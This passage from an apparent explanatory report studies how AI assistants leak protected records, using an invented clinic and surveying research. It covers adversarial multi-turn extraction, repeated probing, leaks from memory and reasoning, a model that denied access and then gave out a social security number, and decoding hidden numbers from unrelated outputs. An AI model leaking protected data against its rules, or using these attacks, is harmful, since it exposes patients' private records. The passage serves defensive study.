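| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

None of these removed the leak, although batching worked much better for most of the other models tested. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. That may be right for finding one rare topic among many thousands of conversations, but a score of 93% means the traffic still reveals a good deal of information.

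An eavesdropper can usually see which server a device is contacting. For patients of Alder House, a connection to an addiction clinic is revealing enough that the topic hardly matters. The topic matters more at a general hospital, or when Nora asks a general-purpose chatbot about addiction. Microsoft advises people who are concerned about this to use a VPN, which hides their traffic from the local network, and to choose assistants that don't stream their answers.

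If a model writes 50 tokens a second, sending them five at a time delays the first words by less than a tenth of a second. Without streaming, a patient would wait four seconds for a reply of 200 tokens, and an eavesdropper could still see its total size and how long it took. To hide both, the hospital would have to pad every reply to the length of the longest and delay it for as long as the longest takes to write.

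## Does a long conversation reveal more than a single question?

A series of questions can reveal more than a single question for three reasons. First, a requester, unlike an eavesdropper, can choose each question based on earlier answers, for example to repeatedly halve a range of possible birth dates. Second, partial answers that are harmless alone can together reveal protected information. Third, earlier text usually stays in the context, so the requester can refer back to it and the model can repeat it.

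### A lift home from Alder House

Suppose Nora's sister Ida drives her home after appointments. Nora has allowed the clinic to tell Ida practical details about her visits, but not what she is being treated for. The clinic's public brochure gives the length of a visit, any preparation and the time between visits for each of twelve treatment programmes.

Ida asks how long Nora's next visit will take, and the assistant says two hours. Five programmes in the brochure have visits of that length. She asks whether Nora may eat breakfast first, and the assistant says yes, which leaves three. Ida sees that these three differ in how often patients come, so she asks when Nora's following visit will be. The assistant says four weeks later. Four programmes have visits four weeks apart, but only the monthly injection for opioid dependence also fits the other two answers.

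No reply broke the clinic's rule, since each gave a practical detail that fits several programmes. Ida used the first two answers to choose her third question, then combined all three answers. Her last message named neither Nora nor a treatment, and the assistant understood it only because the earlier messages were still in the context. Enforcing access limits before the lookup would not have helped, because Ida is allowed to have each of these details.

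### How small answers add up

Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one of twelve programmes takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Ida's three answers supplied about 1.3, 0.7 and 1.6 bits.

In general, let S be the secret and O₁, …, O_T the replies. The average information that the whole conversation gives about S is

I(S; O₁, …, O_T) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(S; O_T | O₁, …, O_T₋₁),

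where each term is what one reply adds to the earlier ones. If no reply adds more than ℓ bits on average, learning a secret of H bits takes at least H/ℓ replies. A yes-or-no answer adds at most one bit, which is why the halving method needs about log₂ N questions.

Under noninterference, every term in the formula is zero, so Paul learns nothing about Nora however many questions he asks. A long conversation is a risk when single replies already leak a little, or when the requester is allowed to see part of a record.

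Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, apply this mathematics to a simulated company assistant with access to internal documents and email. They report that an attacker rebuilt a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 exchanges. The bound on the number of replies is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence. The paper doesn't name the model attacked, give the number of attempts or explain how accuracy was measured. Its graph of growing leakage is only an illustration, and the appendix and evaluation section it refers to are missing. The introduction gives the attack detector's detection rate as 96%, but a table gives it as 75%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate.

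The study's main result may come from individual replies that leaked protected text, rather than from harmless answers adding up. If 90% accuracy means 450 correct words, the 20 replies supplied an average of 22.5 words of the report each, or about a sentence. The study describes plausible ways to attack an assistant, but it doesn't establish how often they work.

### An attacker that plans ahead

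Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) provide better evidence in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*. Their audit, CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage), uses one language model to try to extract a protected fact from another.

The assistant receives a task, one person's profile and labels marking which items it may disclose in that setting. In one scenario, it represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim, but must not reveal the patient's family medical history or mental health conditions. In the other, it uses a candidate's calendar to schedule a job interview, but must not reveal confidential meetings or interviews with other employers.

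The adversary knows the scenario but not the profile. It has up to three parts:

- **A planner** reads the conversation so far. One version keeps a list of intermediate goals, and the other chooses only the next tactic.
- **A question writer** turns the plan into a polite message that fits the task.
- **A predictor**, used in the mental health tests, guesses the protected fact 20 times from varied versions of the conversation. If enough of the guesses agree, the adversary records a prediction.

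After every reply, an auditor with access to the private fact checks whether it has leaked. A leak is explicit if the assistant has stated the fact and implicit if the adversary has confidently predicted it from clues. In one conversation, the assistant mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression. Each conversation ends when the auditor finds a leak, the assistant completes its task or 100 exchanges have passed.

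In one insurance conversation, the assistant first said it had no record of a family history of coronary disease. The adversary then mentioned new guidelines on genetic testing and asked about hereditary markers. This time the assistant disclosed that a relative on the mother's side had died of an early heart attack.

The researchers compared CMPL with two earlier attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker asks single questions without remembering previous replies, while Abdelnabi and colleagues' attacker holds a conversation. For family medical history, the single-question attacker obtained explicit leaks in 15% of cases and the conversational one in 55%. CMPL succeeded in 65% when it planned with intermediate goals and 75% when it planned one step at a time. In the interview scenario, neither earlier attacker obtained anything, while CMPL's success rates ranged from 35% to 55%.

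Each rate comes from only 20 profiles, so the difference between 75% and 55% is 15 conversations versus 11, which could easily be chance. The difference between 15 and the single-question attacker's 3 is much less likely to be chance. That attacker also got as many attempts as the others had turns, so CMPL's advantage over it didn't come merely from asking more often. Better questions may explain part of that advantage, since the attackers differed in more than their memory.

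A stronger adversary did better against the same assistant. For family medical history, the adversary with intermediate goals succeeded in 55% of conversations when it used Llama 3.1 8B, 65% with Qwen 2.5 32B and 90% with Llama 3.1 70B. Das and colleagues call the highest rate nearly double the lowest, but it is only about two thirds higher. An operator can't choose the requester's model, so an assistant that passes a test today may fail against a better attacker later.

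With one version of the planner, the adversary correctly predicted the condition of 70% of patients in the mental health tests, and with the other, 60%. But it also predicted conditions for patients who had none, because it mistook general talk about depression or anxiety for clues. Unlike the auditor, a real requester couldn't tell which predictions were right.

The assistant was always Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model, and its only defence was the labels in its instructions. The results show what can happen with that setup, but they don't measure how often current assistants leak.

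### When the leaks happen

To study timing, the researchers took P_t, the share of conversations that had leaked by turn t, and calculated

γ_t = 1 − (1 − P_t)^(1/t).

γ_t is the constant chance of a leak per turn that would have produced the same total by turn t. In the test on confidential meetings, it peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges for the adversary with intermediate goals, but started high and fell for the adversary that planned one step at a time. If 40% of conversations have leaked by turn 15 and no more leak by turn 100, γ_t falls from 3.3% to 0.5%. It can fall even if the assistant has not become more careful, because the profiles that leak easily do so early and only the harder ones remain.

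Another study suggests that early turns matter most. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) paired AI agents that were cooperating on everyday tasks, with no attacker. Extending the conversation from one turn to six increased the leakage of inappropriate personal details up to threefold. The measure is cumulative, so it couldn't fall, and even a threefold rise means that later turns added less on average than the first.

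*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports that privacy violations rose from 20% in a single-turn test to 45% in a simulated social network. However, the two tests differed in setting as well as length. Agents in the network were eight times as likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing another agent do so, an effect that has little to do with how long one person questions an assistant.

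In the CMPL scenarios, honest requesters finished in two to five exchanges without causing a leak. A limit of ten exchanges would therefore have hardly affected them and would have cut off many of the attacks. But an attacker can open a new conversation and continue from notes, unless the operator counts exchanges across conversations.

### Do several requesters do better than one?

In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coordinated group extracts more private information than a single attacker. They wrote 24 workplace group chats in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each chat, one AI agent could look up a record with five protected fields, but a policy forbade it from posting them. The attackers posed as colleagues and used one of seven approaches, such as claiming urgency or offering to exchange information.

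Half of the runs had one attacker. The other half had four, who could plan in a private channel while another model chose who spoke next. GLM 5.2 played all of these roles. Both sides had 200,000 tokens per run, and the group's planning counted toward that limit. The table shows how often each model leaked at least one field, and how often it looked up protected data when facing one attacker.

| Model holding the record | Leaked to one attacker | Leaked to four attackers | Looked up protected data, one attacker |
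|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59% | 45% | 95% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Groups of attackers had no advantage over single attackers against any model, and the choice of model mattered far more than the number of attackers. Single attackers also tended to get more protected fields at once. Nemotron leaked 85% of the fields to them on average, compared with 68% to groups.

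Repeated requests could still expose a record. In one run, Nemotron looked up the record, withheld it in two replies and posted all five fields in the third. Farajidizaji and colleagues cite earlier work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. That work attributed much of the advantage of longer conversations to repeated attempts and to what attackers learn from refusals.

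These results concern persuading a model to break its rule, and each run stopped at the first leak, so they don't show whether several people can combine answers that are all allowed. Ida and a friend of Nora's could try this without persuading the model to break its rule. One could ask about the length of the visit and breakfast, the other could ask about the next date, and they could then share the answers. Separate accounts also have separate rate limits, whereas the four attackers in the experiment had to share one budget.

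### What earlier text leaves behind

An assistant may have access to a record during one question and lose that access before the next. Otroshi Shahreza tested whether models still repeat a record after losing access to it. In the first turn, a user asked for another person's data, and the model refused but copied the data into its reasoning. The software removed the other person's record from the context, leaving the user's own record and the conversation, including that reasoning. The user then asked what the model had found when it looked up the data.

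Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of the 57 conversations (14%) in which its reasoning already held the record and its first answer withheld it. The share of all its conversations would be lower. In one reply, Olmo said it had no access to the patient's data and then gave the patient's social security number. Apertus 8B repeated part of the record in 2 of 22 such conversations and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other four models never did in a combined 291 conversations.

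The same problem can arise when permissions change. If Nora withdraws Ida's permission halfway through a conversation, the clinic's software has to block new lookups and remove what it already retrieved.

Many assistants also keep memories between conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these memories let an assistant work out something that no single session contains. In its main example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a later session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. The assistant can then connect the user with the programme, the place and the date, and might do so during an ordinary task such as writing a packing list.

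Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. Three models checked that no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and at least two of them had to recover it from the whole history. The researchers then gave the sessions to six memory systems and had the model Qwen3.5 9B carry out a later task that didn't require the fact. They told it not to volunteer unnecessary private information. A case counted as a leak if at least two of three answers stated the complete connection between the person, service, place and date.

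The memory systems leaked in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. Supplying every session in full raised the rate to 22.9%, and supplying no history reduced it to zero. Nobody was trying to extract anything, so the rates are weak evidence of what a determined requester could obtain.

Leaks depended on the links between records as well as their contents. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced shared names and identifiers with different labels in each record but left the service, place and date visible. Leaks fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The assistant also became less helpful in tasks that relied on remembered content. Masking personal details stopped the leaks in both systems, but it cut the share of tasks completed with the first system from 20% to 5%.

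Deleting old text reduces what the model can connect or repeat, but the requester still remembers the answers. Balashov and colleagues suggest making sensitive context expire after a few turns to hinder an attacker. The assistant in the CMPL audit kept only its last five exchanges word for word and a summary of the rest, but it still leaked. Ida could ask each of her questions in a new conversation, naming Nora every time, and reach the same conclusion.

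### Why checking each message isn't enough

A filter that examines one message at a time would pass all of Ida's questions and all of the replies. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. The conversation as a whole violates a policy, but the highest risk score g of any single turn stays below the alarm threshold τ:

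max g(tᵢ) < τ.

A second score, which accounts for earlier turns, does cross its own threshold. Their system calculates such a score from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the assistant is becoming more willing to comply.

They tested it on 750 gradually escalating attacks and 222 harmless conversations, all from human sources. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 92% of the time. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model that read the whole transcript, did so 99.7% of the time. Reading the whole conversation can therefore work well for detecting attacks that escalate.

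Ida stays on the subject without escalating, and any driver might ask the same questions. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in how their system handles accumulated personal details. Harmless test conversations about famous people such as Marie Curie could score as more revealing than attacks on invented people, because they mentioned more names and places. A count of personal details doesn't show whether the requester is allowed to have them, or what they imply together. Checking one transcript also misses what Ida asked last week or what somebody else asked from another account.

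### Keeping a running total

An operator could instead record what each requester has learned about each record subject. Two systems from 2026 do something similar for other purposes. *CAMP* (2026) keeps a register of the personal details that a user mentions to an assistant, and intervenes before the combination could identify the user to the company running the model. *PlanTwin* (2026) limits what a cloud-based model learns about objects in a private system. It gives each kind of field a weight, adds up the weights of the fields disclosed about an object o,

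B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o),

and blocks any disclosure that would take the total over a limit. The paper describes this as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

To use such a total, Alder House would have to know who is asking and whom each question concerns. That means recognising Ida across sessions and devices, and working out that "the one after that" refers to Nora's visit. The clinic would also have to count what refusals and confirmed guesses reveal, not just the facts the assistant states.

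Choosing the weights is difficult because how much a detail reveals depends on what the requester already knows. The four-week interval alone fits four programmes, but combined with the answers to Ida's other questions it fits only one. A better method would keep a list of the programmes that fit everything she has learned and refuse any question that could leave only one. It would refuse her question about the next date, because every possible answer would single out a programme. Like a simulatable auditor, the software can decide this without using the true date, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

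Even that method can't account for everything Ida knows. If she drives Nora home after each visit, she will know how often the visits happen without asking the assistant. She might also see a medicine box in Nora's kitchen.

The limit can also leak private information. *PlanTwin* allows different limits for objects of different sensitivity. If Alder House set a lower limit for patients with opioid dependence, an early refusal would suggest that diagnosis. To avoid this, the clinic would need to apply the same limit to everyone.

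Keeping a separate total of disclosures for each requester wouldn't stop Ida from pooling answers with Nora's friend. A single total for all requesters would limit what they could learn together, but then the friend could use up the allowance and leave Ida unable to find out when to collect Nora. If the assistant refused Ida's first question, she could also infer that someone else had been asking about her sister.

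The totals can't reset each day, because requesters remember earlier answers. Repeating a fact the requester already knows could add nothing to the total, but a new fact would have to count for as long as it remained sensitive. The clinic would then have a permanent list of who had asked about which patient, and it would have to protect that list as carefully as the medical records.

The clinic could avoid most of this by deciding in advance what a driver like Ida needs to know and checking what those details reveal together. If the assistant tells her only when to collect Nora, Ida will eventually learn that the visits are four weeks apart, but four programmes will still match that schedule.

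## Does randomness in the output protect the record?

Paul can also repeat one question instead of planning a series of different ones. Most assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same question about Nora can get a different reply each time. This makes a single reply weaker evidence about her record, but Paul can collect more evidence by asking again.

### How a model draws its words

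At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token, a process called sampling. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j).

A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the top one. A temperature of T raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T.

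Suppose a reply about Nora depends on whether one word begins a refusal or a leak. At temperature 1, the refusal has a probability of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, so the model leaks in about 0.04% of replies instead of 2%. Temperature 2 reduces the odds to 7 to 1, so it leaks in 12.5% of replies. At temperature 0 it never leaks, but it would leak every time if the leak were the more likely choice.

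The same rule applies to refusals that depend on the record. Suppose that at temperature 1 the assistant refuses 60% of the time for patients and 40% of the time for other people, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. At temperature 0 it would refuse for every patient and nobody else, and Paul would need only one question. If the rates were 40% and 15%, the assistant would never refuse for either group at temperature 0, so refusals would no longer distinguish them. An operator can't assume that a lower temperature is safer.

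Some definitions of noninterference don't account for how often each reply occurs. Koleini and colleagues describe one, generalised noninterference, which requires that whatever a user sees could also have happened with different secret inputs. An assistant that refuses 90% of the time for patients and 10% for others can meet this requirement, because it could either answer or refuse in both cases. The probabilistic definition from Wutschitz and colleagues compares the probabilities of the replies, so it rules such an assistant out.

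### What repeating a question achieves

If an assistant leaks a protected fact with probability p in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of leaking the record, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chance is already better than even after 35 attempts. At twenty questions a day, Paul can make 100 attempts in five days.

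Repeating a probe also helps when the only clue is a refusal. Suppose the assistant refuses 40% of the time when Paul's guess is right and never when it is wrong. One refusal then confirms the guess. A right guess has a 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, chance of producing no refusal in six probes, so Paul can drop a guess after six ordinary replies and rarely be wrong.

The evidence builds up more slowly if wrong guesses sometimes cause refusals too. Suppose they do so 15% of the time. Paul multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent replies, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

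log odds after = log odds before + sum of log(likelihood ratio of each reply).

In natural logarithms, each refusal adds ln(0.40 ÷ 0.15) = 0.981, and every other reply adds ln(0.60 ÷ 0.85) = −0.348. If the guess is right, the average gain per probe is

0.40 × 0.981 − 0.60 × 0.348 = 0.183.

To go from even odds to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, Paul needs a total of ln 19 = 2.944. Dividing by 0.183 gives about 16 probes.

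That is an average, and actual results vary by chance. Seven refusals in 16 probes would give him odds of 42 to 1 that his guess is right, but six would give him only 11 to 1. If the guess is wrong, he needs about 20 probes to be equally confident that it is wrong. If he starts with a 10% suspicion instead of even odds, he needs about 28 to confirm a right guess.

### Rates across people and rates across attempts

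These calculations require the chance that the assistant refuses when someone repeats a question about *one* record, but most experiments measure the share of many different records for which it refuses when asked once.

In Otroshi Shahreza's study, for example, Qwen3 32B's refusal rates were 75% for people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% for people without one. One refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises Paul's suspicion from 10% to 25%. The study ran at temperature 0, where the same context and question should produce the same reply, so a second and third refusal add no evidence. If the three refusals were independent evidence, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and his suspicion would rise to 75%.

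Raising the temperature wouldn't necessarily make the larger figure correct. The model might refuse 75% of the time for every person with a diagnosis, in which case each repeated question would add as much evidence as the first. Or it might always refuse for 75% of those people and never for the rest, in which case repeats would add nothing. Both patterns give a 75% refusal rate across people, so a researcher has to ask about the same record many times to tell them apart.

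Rewording the question can produce new evidence even at temperature 0. For example, Paul could ask in English and then in French, and the study's scenarios also differed in the language of the request. But both of Paul's questions concern the same record under the same rule, so whatever made the model refuse one may make it refuse the other.

Such dependence can greatly reduce the value of repeats. If every pair of replies about a record has a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is about as informative as averaging

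n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent replies. With ρ = 0.2, Paul's 16 probes are worth only four, and no number of probes is worth more than five. Four independent probes at the rates above would take him from even odds to about 2 to 1 on average, instead of 19 to 1.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks accumulate when a model samples its output. They invented ten users with an average of 147 personal details each and had assistants write messages for them, such as a loan application or a note to a landlord. Another model checked whether each message stated a detail that the recipient shouldn't be given. Over 40 tasks, GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of the details at least once when it wrote one message per task, and 25.1% when it wrote five.

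If every detail had the same independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would have exposed 1 − 0.904⁵, or 40%. The observed total was lower, which suggests that some details leak easily and others hardly ever. For example, both results would fit if 29% of the details had a one-in-three chance of leaking in each round and the rest never leaked. More rounds would then expose at most 29% in total.

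These tests show that checking only one reply per question can understate what a model will disclose, although nobody was attacking the assistant and the details belonged to the user it was writing for. Training can reduce leaks without removing the randomness. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model leaked about 26% of details on the same benchmark, over 48 tasks with five replies each, and under 5% after training on when to share information.

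### How many questions does a secret take?

Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), looked for a general relationship between the information in each reply and the number of queries an attacker needs. They write Z for what the attacker observes, T for the target and I(Z;T) for the average number of bits that one observation reveals about the target. For a permitted error rate α, they give the minimum number of queries as

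N ≥ log₂(1/α) ÷ I(Z;T).

The researchers tested this on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attackers tried to extract a hidden system prompt, to get harmful content past a model's safety training, or to recover articles that the researchers had made the model "unlearn". The attackers saw either the answer alone or the answer with the model's reasoning, its token scores or both.

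When attackers adapted each query to earlier replies, doubling the information leaked halved the number of queries they needed. Such a relationship has a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attackers needed about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with token scores, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. The pattern did not appear when attackers merely paraphrased their request, where slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26.

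Lower temperatures reduced the leak and raised the number of queries the attacker needed. Extra randomness therefore helped the attacker in these tests, probably because it made unlikely replies appear more often.

Part of the inverse relationship may come from how the study measures information. It measures how much the model's replies reveal about whether the attack succeeded, and the researchers judge success from those same replies. An attack that succeeds more often needs fewer queries, and as long as successes are rare, its replies also carry more information by this measure. The number of queries would therefore tend to fall as the measured information rises, even without a deeper law.

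The formula also fails for yes-or-no facts, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as general. With refusal rates of 40% and 15% and even starting odds, each probe reveals about 0.058 bits. For a 5% error rate, the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 20 ÷ 0.058, or 74 probes, but Paul needs 16 to 20 on average. The formula overestimates because it requires log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, when a yes-or-no fact contains at most one. An operator who relied on this formula to set a limit of 70 questions would allow Paul far more than he needs.

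Their version for secrets with K possible values is sounder:

N ≥ ((1 − α) log₂ K − 1) ÷ I(Z;T).

At 0.058 bits per reply, finding a birth date among 36,500 would take at least 230 questions.

None of the three attacks closely resembles a search for a fact in someone's record. Extracting the hidden system prompt is the closest, since the prompt is protected text in the context. But the prompt is a long passage, and Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for similarity to the original. A birth date with one wrong digit is useless for an identity check, and revealing that Nora is a patient takes only a single bit. The unlearned articles came from the model's training, not its context, and the attack that seeks harmful content isn't trying to recover a hidden fact. The inverse relationship may well hold for records, but the figures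 of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen don't apply to them.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply

Even when a clinic sets the temperature to 0, Paul's repeats often differ on a shared server, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change a result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

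Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how server load can change a reply. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the model's scores. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

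The lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

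Changes of this kind are rare at any one token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's choices when it ran alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4% of steps where the top two tokens had the closest scores. The variation also wasn't random in the usual sense, because batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical results. A demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with one reply changing at its 58th token in a batch of eight but not in batches of 32 or 128.

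*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing cached computation can also change a reply, even when a server handles requests one at a time instead of in batches. Paul's own first question could therefore affect the reply to his second.

If the model strongly favours refusing a question about Nora's record, it will still refuse when the server load changes, but it may not if it only slightly favours refusing. In that case, Paul might get both a refusal and a different answer by asking at a quiet hour and a busy one. But he can't count 100 repeats as 100 independent draws, because most will follow one of a few arithmetic paths. The clinic can't rely on this variation for protection, since nobody designed it to hide anything.

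### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy uses randomness that someone has designed for this purpose. Let M be a system that gives random replies, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible replies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Since D and D′ can swap places, the likelihood ratio of any reply lies between e^−ε and e^ε. A model's ordinary sampling doesn't guarantee any such limit. If the model refuses 40% of the time for a right guess and never for a wrong one, the ratio for a refusal is infinite and no finite value of ε fits. An operator might measure a small ratio for one question, but the next question could have a much larger one. The question doesn't even have to be about the record. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated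 Outputs* that a secret in the context can affect the probabilities of unrelated text.

The guarantee weakens as replies accumulate. Each reply can add at most ε to the logarithm of Paul's odds, so k replies with fresh noise can add at most kε. The limit on the combined ratio is then e^(kε). The table applies this limit with ε = 0.1 and an initial suspicion of 10%.

| Replies | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible suspicion |
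|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 30 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 148 | 94% |

These are worst cases, and typical replies reveal less. Refusal rates of 40% and 15% correspond to an ε of 0.98, which would allow a ratio of about 6.5 million after 16 probes, whereas Paul's 16 probes produced a ratio of about 19. But an operator who wants a guarantee must plan for the worst case. To keep the combined ratio below 2 over 100 replies, each reply needs an ε below 0.007.

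That much noise would make an answer about one person useless. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to whether Nora is a patient and sometimes flips the answer at random. To satisfy ε = 0.1, it can give the true answer at most 52.5% of the time. Paul learns almost nothing, and so does anyone with a legitimate reason to ask. Differential privacy is much better suited to figures about groups. A standard method for a count adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 a hospital could report how many patients it saw last year with an average error of ten. For questions about Nora, software that ignores her record protects her completely without noise.

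### Drawing the noise only once

An attacker can average out noise that is drawn afresh for each reply, even though it looks safer than reused noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), using invented firms that repeatedly asked a cloud model about the same confidential prices and costs. Software disguised the numbers before sending them, and an attacker in the role of the cloud provider tried to work out a product's profit margin to within five percentage points.

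One disguise added noise modelled on differential privacy. With the noise at its weakest setting, the attacker found the margin in 19% of cases after one query, no better than the 20% it could achieve from industry figures alone. After 16 queries, each with fresh noise, it succeeded in 51% of cases, so a test of only the first query would have wrongly suggested that the disguise worked.

Another disguise replaced the numbers with different ones in the same order. Sixteen queries raised the attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points when the software drew new replacements for each query, but by only 0.6 points when it kept one set throughout.

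*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast. With fresh noise at an ε of 0.05, the average error in an attacker's reconstruction fell from 16.4% after one query to 6.4% after 16. When the system added noise to the underlying values once and reused the result, the error stayed at 22.8%.

Reusing a noisy answer is harder at Alder House, where Paul can reword his question or open another account. The software would have to recognise all the versions as the same question about Nora and give the same noisy answer to each. Even then, if it kept that answer until she booked and then drew another, Paul could ask every day, and a change from "no" to "yes" would tell him that something in her record had changed.

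## Can replies to harmless questions carry traces of a private record?

Paul could also ask the assistant for something that has nothing to do with Nora, such as a list of random numbers. If her record is in the context, it can slightly change which numbers the model writes. Someone who has learned how the model behaves may be able to infer the record from the numbers. An ordinary filter won't catch this leak, because the question is harmless and the reply neither states nor implies anything about her.

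### How a record affects unrelated words

A model computes the probability of each token from everything in its context, so Nora's record can change those probabilities whatever the question is. The change may be tiny for any one word, but small changes can add up over a reply of hundreds of words.

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this effect semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. For example, given a prompt about a man who likes yellow, a model may generate text in which he drives a school bus.

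The fact doesn't have to be about the same person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Henry likes koalas" and asked them to name Michael's favourite food. All nine still tended to give answers closer in meaning to koalas than they did without the first sentence. The researchers also measured next-word probabilities in four models. When a sentence described someone walking past a cosmetics store or another place with a gender stereotype, the odds that the next word would be the pronoun matching the stereotype roughly doubled.

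The effect also depends on how much freedom the model has in its reply. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied hidden instructions rather than private records. They found that the choice of instructions explained 43% of the variation in answers to maths problems, which a model can work through in many ways, but only 2% for general-knowledge questions with fixed answers.

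### Recovering a number from other numbers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a guessing game. A challenger gives a model a context in which some statement, such as that a person is pregnant, is either true or false. The attacker sends the model permitted questions, reads the replies and guesses whether the statement is true.

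The attacker prepares by running the same public model with contexts it has written itself. Since it planted the secrets, it knows which replies came from which secret, and it can train a second model, the decoder, to tell them apart. During the game, it compares how probable the replies r₁, …, r_k to its questions p₁, …, p_k are in each case:

L_b = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b),

where b is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The attacker chooses the b with the larger L. The ratio of L₁ to L₀ is the combined likelihood ratio of the replies, which grows with repeated questions as described in the previous section.

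The researchers tested eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it. All eight models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave them ordinary tasks, such as listing random numbers, writing a recipe or inventing sports statistics, and trained decoders on the replies.

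The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked a little with shorter secrets, but the decoders did no better than guessing on secrets of four digits or more.

The attacker got the 82% result by working out the secret number one digit at a time. It asked for random four-digit numbers, guessed the secret's first digit, then asked for numbers beginning with that digit to guess the next, and so on. This raised the recovery rate for Opus from 44% to 82% but lowered it for Gemini from 44% to 23%. The decoder's training data excluded the tested numbers, so the decoder can't have memorised them.

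These figures are best cases, because the researchers reported the combination of task and decoder that worked best for each model. Lists of numbers with the same length as the secret leaked the most, while recipes and other open-ended tasks leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

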